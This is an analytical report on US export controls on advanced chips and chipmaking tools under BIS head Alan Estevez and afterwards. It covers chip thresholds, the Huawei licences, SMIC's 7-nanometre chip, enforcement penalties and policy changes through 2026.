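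*(The A100's figures are Nvidia's own, including the area that Nvidia gives on its developer site. The A800's link speed and the H20's figures are those reported when the chips came out, and the H20's area assumes that it uses the same piece of silicon as the H100.)*

The H20 misses the lower category by 32 points, or just over 1%. It is much slower than the A100 at arithmetic, but its reported memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads its own memory, is about 4,000 gigabytes per second, roughly double the A100's. BIS's 2023 rule closed the gap that the A800 used, but neither of its measures counts memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, as opposed to training one.

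### More countries

The October 2022 rule applied to China, and BIS added Macau in January 2023. In October 2023, BIS extended the chip controls to three of its existing country groups, except for close partners. These groups include the countries under American arms embargoes, including China, and others that raise national security or missile concerns, such as Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

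Officials presume denial for buyers in Macau and the embargoed countries. They presume approval for buyers in the other countries covered, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country. A Chinese company building a data centre in Abu Dhabi could therefore expect a refusal, even though an Emirati company building one there could expect a licence. The restrictions on supplying advanced chip factories and supercomputers also grew to cover all the embargoed countries.

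### Comment after the fact

Estevez had promised Toomey that companies would get a reasonable chance to comment on rules "except in extraordinary circumstances". BIS consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, before putting the October 2022 rule into force in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October. It invited public comments only after releasing the rule, and later extended the original December deadline.

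BIS could lawfully issue the rule without first taking public comment because section 1762 of ECRA exempts it from notice and comment. BIS also claimed a separate exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. It could instead have controlled the chipmaking equipment under section 1758, which covers emerging and foundational technologies and would have required a comment period, but it wrote that it was not using that section because the need was urgent. Toomey had spent much of 2021 pressing for faster work under section 1758, but the most important technology control of Estevez's tenure was issued without it.

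In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended its claim of urgency by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines and parts. That is plausible, and publishing a proposal would have given them the same warning. But the argument applies to almost any product that China wants to buy, so accepting it would make extraordinary circumstances routine. Estevez's account of the timing doesn't support the claim of urgency. After explaining that BIS had been working on the rule for a while, he told CNAS, "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it."

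The 2023 rule is easier to defend. BIS again skipped the proposal stage, but it had 43 sets of comments on the first rule to work from and gave companies 30 days before most of the changes took effect.

### Acting before the allies

The controls were unilateral at first, and BIS used that word in the rule. Estevez had written in 2021 that BIS should act alone when effective controls with other countries "cannot be achieved". Nobody had established that they couldn't be in October 2022, when talks were still going on with Japan and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers of chipmaking machines. Estevez described the American move as a "down payment" to show the two countries that Washington had "skin in the game". He was using unilateral controls to persuade other countries to join, which his written answer had not ruled out.

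Estevez had a reasonable defence of the controls' effectiveness. In July he had told senators that a unilateral control fails if foreign suppliers can fill the gap. In October he said that only American companies made the roughly 11 tools on the new list, and that he expected a deal before foreign competitors could develop their own versions.

Japan's controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch licensing rules for some advanced lithography machines followed in September. Neither government named China. It is disputed how closely the three countries' rules match. Kendler told the Banking Committee in July 2024 that the Dutch and Japanese restrictions were "comparable to ours", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Presses BIS About Possible Use of FDP Rule*. But BIS was still pressing both countries for stronger controls, and Senator Chris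 Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, understood that progress had fallen short of expectations.

Allies had reason to object, especially to the foreign direct product rules, which restrict what their companies may sell to China. Estevez said that he had met little friction and that some governments preferred to let Washington be "the bad guy". He offered to exempt countries that adopted similar controls, as BIS had done with its Russia controls. He was in the middle of a negotiation, so his account is weak evidence of what the allies thought.

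### What industry objected to

Some complaints were about the rule's drafting. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand the rule, and another said that BIS itself had not seemed ready to explain it. BIS rejected the first criticism but still simplified the chip calculation.

The more serious objection was that the controls would hurt American companies and help Chinese ones. Commenters said that foreign products would replace American ones, that Chinese suppliers of materials had already benefited, and that China might flood the market with cheap older chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had targeted "key gateway items" that China could not make itself. It acknowledged that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gaps, and said that a flood of older chips would be a matter for other authorities.

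Estevez was less willing to concede this. He told CSIS in 2025 that Beijing had decided on self-sufficiency years earlier and that nothing BIS did was speeding it up. China's *Made in China 2025* plan, which dates from 2015, supports the first claim, but the second is harder to believe because a Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy American machines has a strong new reason to buy Chinese ones. Estevez also made the better argument for the controls, which is that they make the Chinese machines harder to build.

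Another commenter pointed out that China's weapons mostly use older chips. BIS answered that the most advanced weapons, and the supercomputers that help design them, need advanced chips.

### Estevez, Raimondo and the White House

In September 2022, before BIS issued the rule, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan announced the policy, saying that staying "only a couple of generations ahead" of rivals was no longer enough. BIS later cited his remarks as a preview of the controls. The White House was also involved in the details. Estevez recalled a Sunday afternoon call with Sullivan and Raimondo about "the minutia of the parameter of some export control rule". Sullivan and Raimondo also worked on the negotiations with allies.

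Raimondo recruited Estevez, and he summarised her instructions as "Go protect national security". He said nobody had ever told him to balance the controls against trade, and that he did not coordinate with his trade counterpart at Commerce. He ran the review, met his staff weekly to choose the next target, and turned the policy into rules. For the 2023 correction, he talked to chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while BIS staff worked out the new measure with an advisory committee.

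Most of this account comes from Estevez himself, who had no reason to play down his access to the White House, but it fits the public record. His superiors decided to hold China back as far as possible, and his bureau was responsible for how the thresholds worked, including the one that failed.

### Chip policy since January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued a much wider rule on AI chips, known as the AI diffusion rule. It required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with easy terms for close allies and limits on how many could go to most other countries. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence, and operators of large data centres could qualify for approval by meeting security requirements. The rule also controlled the export of the most advanced models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Estevez pointed out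 that the incoming administration would have 120 days to change it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The China thresholds outlasted the diffusion rule, but the policy behind them changed. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, citing the chip's memory and link speeds, which the 2023 thresholds don't cover. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue. In December he said he would allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip, in return for 25% of the revenue.

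BIS put the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions, for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS had also used total processing performance under Estevez, and now used it to define which chips China might be allowed to buy. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the level at which BIS had presumed denial under Estevez.

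Some senators have tried to take part of the decision on chip exports away from the executive branch. In May 2025 Cotton, who had held up Estevez's nomination in 2021, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to build location checks into advanced chips. In December 2025 Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed the SAFE Chips Act, which would, for 30 months, make Commerce refuse licences for chips above the existing limits. Both bills went to the Banking Committee.

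## What BIS did about Huawei and SMIC under Estevez

### Huawei's licences

For most of Estevez's first year, American companies could still get licences to sell goods below the 5G level to Huawei. Under this policy, which dated from the first Trump administration, Intel sold laptop processors to Huawei and Qualcomm sold it 4G phone chips. On 28 February 2023, Estevez told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the policy was still in effect, but that "all those things are under assessment".

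BIS had apparently already begun to act. Whitten, Dombek and Blanquart reported in *Breaking the Link*, a note for exporters, that according to industry sources BIS had put all pending Huawei applications on hold as early as the day before. It had also begun telling some companies that they would get no more licences for chips. A hold let BIS stop new sales without amending a rule, but companies that already had licences could keep shipping.

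In May 2023 Reuters reported that BIS had prepared rules to revoke existing licences too, but that the administration had held back sensitive measures after the Chinese spy balloon incident to limit damage to relations with Beijing. When Hagerty raised the report at a Banking Committee hearing on 31 May, Kendler answered that "we do not have a draft rule in place at this time". He asked whether anyone had told BIS to back off, and she said only that the issue was "under deep analysis" (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty Asks Why Biden Administration is Delaying Expanded Export Controls on Huawei*, 2023). Her first answer doesn't contradict Reuters, since BIS could have drafted a rule and shelved it.

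BIS revoked some of the licences on 7 May 2024, more than fourteen months after Estevez called the policy "under assessment". A month earlier Huawei had released a laptop with a new Intel processor, which angered Republicans in Congress. Commerce would not name the companies affected, but Intel and Qualcomm confirmed the revocations in securities filings (Clarke, *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei*). Qualcomm's licence had covered 4G and Wi-Fi chips (FOX Business, *US blocks some Intel, Qualcomm exports to China over Beijing's objections*).

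By then the American companies had little to lose. Huawei sold only about five million computers a year, roughly 2% of the market, according to an analyst cited in *Huawei’s licenses to buy chips from Qualcomm and Intel revoked* (Hawkins and Wasson, 2024). Qualcomm already expected its chip sales to Huawei to end that year. BIS licences normally last four years, so any from 2020 had only months left. Huawei had more to lose, because it still relied on Intel for its laptops.

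Critics argued that the licences had helped Huawei recover. *US revokes export licences to sell chips to Huawei, sources say* (Alper and Potkin, 2024) cites an estimate that Huawei's smartphone sales rose 64% year on year in the first six weeks of 2024. The licences may have kept Huawei in the phone business until then, but they don't explain the jump, because the phone behind it ran on a chip that SMIC had made in China.

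BIS did not put Honor, Huawei's former phone brand, on the Entity List under Estevez. McCaul had asked for a listing and received a reply of just over one page on 20 September 2021, the day before Estevez's hearing. In January 2023 McCaul, by then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), complained that the End-User Review Committee had never briefed his committee on Honor. His list of unanswered requests also included the written questions that followed Estevez's July 2022 House hearing.

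### The chip in the Mate 60

In March 2022, before Estevez took office, McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio of Florida complained that BIS was denying less than 1% of applications to sell to SMIC. They wanted the limit in the company's Entity List entry raised from 10 to 16 nanometres and its wording changed from "uniquely required" to "capable of producing". Nearly nine months later, BIS sent a two-page reply without the licensing data they had requested. By then the October 2022 rule had met part of their demand by restricting supplies to China's advanced chip factories, but SMIC kept the machines it had already bought.

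In August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 phone. Bloomberg had one taken apart and found a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, two generations beyond the 14-nanometre chips covered by the rule. SMIC had used machines from the Dutch company ASML and the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to a Bloomberg story carried by AJOT. All the machines had reached China before the American and Dutch restrictions took effect.

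SMIC did not have extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns in one pass. The older kind uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which limits how closely it can print lines. Half the distance from one line to the next can't be smaller than about a quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the lens gathers. For the best of these machines, that is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. The densest layers of a 7-nanometre chip need 15 to 20. (The "7" is the name of a generation and doesn't measure anything on the chip.)

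A factory can get around the limit by building the pattern in several passes. In the simplest version, it prints every second line, then the lines in between. In another, it coats the sides of each line and removes the line, which leaves two thinner ones. It can repeat the process to get four. The Taiwanese company TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with the older machines in 2018, so SMIC was using a known method.

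Each extra pass takes time and adds another chance of misalignment or contamination. This lowers the yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. If a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 600 phone chips, each working chip costs about $19 at a 90% yield and about $56 at a 30% yield.

Low yield is a worse problem for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger. If flaws land at random and half of all phone-sized chips have none, only 1 in 256 chips eight times as large would have none (½ to the eighth power). Manufacturers can still use many flawed large chips by switching off the faulty parts, but this doesn't eliminate the disadvantage of size.

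### "Potentially, yes"

BIS said in September 2023 that it was looking into the "purported" 7-nanometre chip. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 21 March 2024, McCaul asked Estevez whether SMIC had violated American export rules. "Potentially, yes," Estevez answered. McCaul replied, "I'm not a scientist, but I would say they did", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says*. Estevez would not confirm an investigation, but said BIS shared the lawmakers' concerns.

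He then played down the achievement. He said that SMIC's process had a low yield that no commercial company could sustain, and that its tools, obtained before BIS restricted them, would "ossify over time". The first argument is weak because Huawei had no better supplier and SMIC, which has state backing, did not need to be as profitable as an ordinary company. The second depended on other governments, because chipmaking machines need spare parts and servicing, and Washington was still trying to persuade Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and South Korea to restrict both.

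The date when SMIC bought its tools also doesn't settle whether it broke the law. The August 2020 rule on Huawei depends on what equipment a factory uses, so SMIC could have bought every machine legally and still have broken the rule by making the chip for Huawei without a licence.

Proving SMIC's guilt was difficult because BIS would have to show which machines the company used, inside factories that American officials could not inspect without Beijing's cooperation. This is a fair reason for Estevez's caution about SMIC, but a weaker one for delay in listing the smaller companies suspected of helping Huawei, because a listing takes far less evidence.

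### Listings, staff and fines

BIS kept adding Chinese companies to the Entity List. The total rose from nearly 600 in July 2022 to nearly 700 by May 2023, including over 200 added under Biden, according to Kendler's testimony in SIFMA's *Countering China* (2023). On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before the administration ended, BIS added 140 more entities, most of them Chinese. They included chipmakers with suspected links to Huawei, such as Swaysure and Qingdao Si'En. BIS also tightened the terms for SMIC.

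Press reports had said in March that officials were considering action against Huawei's network of potential chipmaking partners, so some of these companies had months to stock up. A listing would have stopped them sooner, but BIS had to get other departments to agree.

Estevez responded to complaints about pace mostly by citing limited resources. He told the House in March 2024 that he had only 150 enforcement agents, 25 more than BIS had in 2021. His staff had to pull data by hand to answer congressional requests because the bureau's computer systems dated from the mid-2000s. He asked for another $32 million.

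Democratic staff on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations agreed with Estevez about BIS's funding. Their report, *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), found that the budget for BIS's core export control work had been flat since 2010 after inflation, while its yearly licensing workload had doubled from about 20,000 in 2012 to over 40,000 in 2023. The whole bureau cost $191 million a year, less than the price of two fighter jets. It had 11 export control officers abroad to check in person where goods had gone, up from nine in March 2022.

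But the staff also called enforcement "inadequate at every level", and lack of money doesn't explain all their findings. BIS let chip companies decide how to comply, without requiring any particular safeguard in their compliance programmes or any outside review of them. It rarely accused companies of knowingly breaking the rules, and it had not imposed the larger fines that its own officials said were needed. The investigation began with American chips in Russian weapons, but these weaknesses also affect controls on China.

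BIS's record on fines is more mixed than the staff's criticism suggests. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling disk drives to Huawei without a licence, which BIS called its largest standalone administrative penalty. Two large cases over shipments to Huawei and SMIC were settled only after Estevez left.

| Company | Settled | Customer | Shipments | Value of goods | Penalty |
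|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | April 2023 | Huawei | August 2020 to September 2021 | $1.1 billion | $300 million |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | SMIC | 2021 and 2022 | $126 million | $252 million |
| Bosch | June 2026 | Huawei | September 2020 to September 2024 | $72 million | $36 million |

Seagate paid a penalty of about 27 cents per dollar of goods, while Applied Materials paid two dollars, the legal maximum. BIS (2026) announced that Applied Materials had sent ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity, to South Korea for assembly and then on to China. Freifeld and Ward (2026) reported in *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* that the customer was SMIC. Fenwick (2026) counted 56 such shipments in *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*.

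The German company Bosch supplied Huawei with sensors and software for four years, which covered most of Estevez's term, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). The sales totaled $72 million, according to Morales's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (2026).

The Trump administration presents its enforcement as far tougher than Biden's, but its comparison appears to use only 2024, a year of low penalties. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) claimed an eighteen-fold increase in penalties "over the Biden administration". The figure appears to come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, which compares about $324 million in 2025 with about $16 million in 2024. Seagate's 2023 penalty alone was nearly as large as the 2025 total.

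Totals like these also omit cases that officials drop. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported insiders' allegations that investigations had "died inside Commerce" under Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor. The joint statement instead cites 17 people charged with smuggling chips, and both accounts could be true.

### The same question for Kessler and Peters

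In 2025 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked two nominees in writing whether Huawei and SMIC had violated American law by producing 7-nanometre chips with American technology. In his answers to the committee, Jeffrey Kessler, nominated to Estevez's old post, declined to prejudge any company but promised to review the case and consider a response, including on existing licences.

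David Peters, nominated to run enforcement under Kessler, answered "Yes" in the Senate Banking Committee's *Questions for Mr. David Peters* (2025). He went further than Estevez had while in office, but he gave no reasons and was not yet responsible for bringing a case. The committee approved him 13 to 11, along party lines, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee, Advanced by Senate Panel, Commits to 'Vigorous' Enforcement*.

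By early December 2026, BIS had penalized SMIC's suppliers, but no penalty against SMIC itself over the Huawei chip had become public. Almost every chip case in BIS's enforcement surge of early 2026 involved goods for SMIC, according to the research firm Kharon. SMIC has far fewer assets and customers within reach of American law than its American suppliers do.

### Companies owned by listed companies

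Warren also asked both nominees about the front companies that Huawei and SMIC were using to keep buying American technology. Under Estevez, the Entity List did not automatically cover subsidiaries of the companies named on it. BIS had to find and list Huawei's affiliates one by one, and Huawei could create new ones faster than a committee of several departments could vote on them.

BIS changed this under Kessler in late September 2025, with a rule extending the licence requirements to any company at least half owned by listed companies. The rule shifted work from BIS to exporters, who had to find out who owned their customers. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and Kessler later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

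The notice gives no reason for the delay, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links it to the trade truce with Beijing. Kessler had answered "No" when Warren asked whether he would relax controls on a strategic technology at Xi Jinping's request. The suspension doesn't clearly contradict that answer, because Huawei and SMIC stay on the list and the rule applied to companies based on their ownership, not to a particular technology. During the suspension, exporters still don't need a licence to sell many ordinary American goods to an unlisted company that Huawei wholly owns, as long as Huawei itself has no part in the deal.
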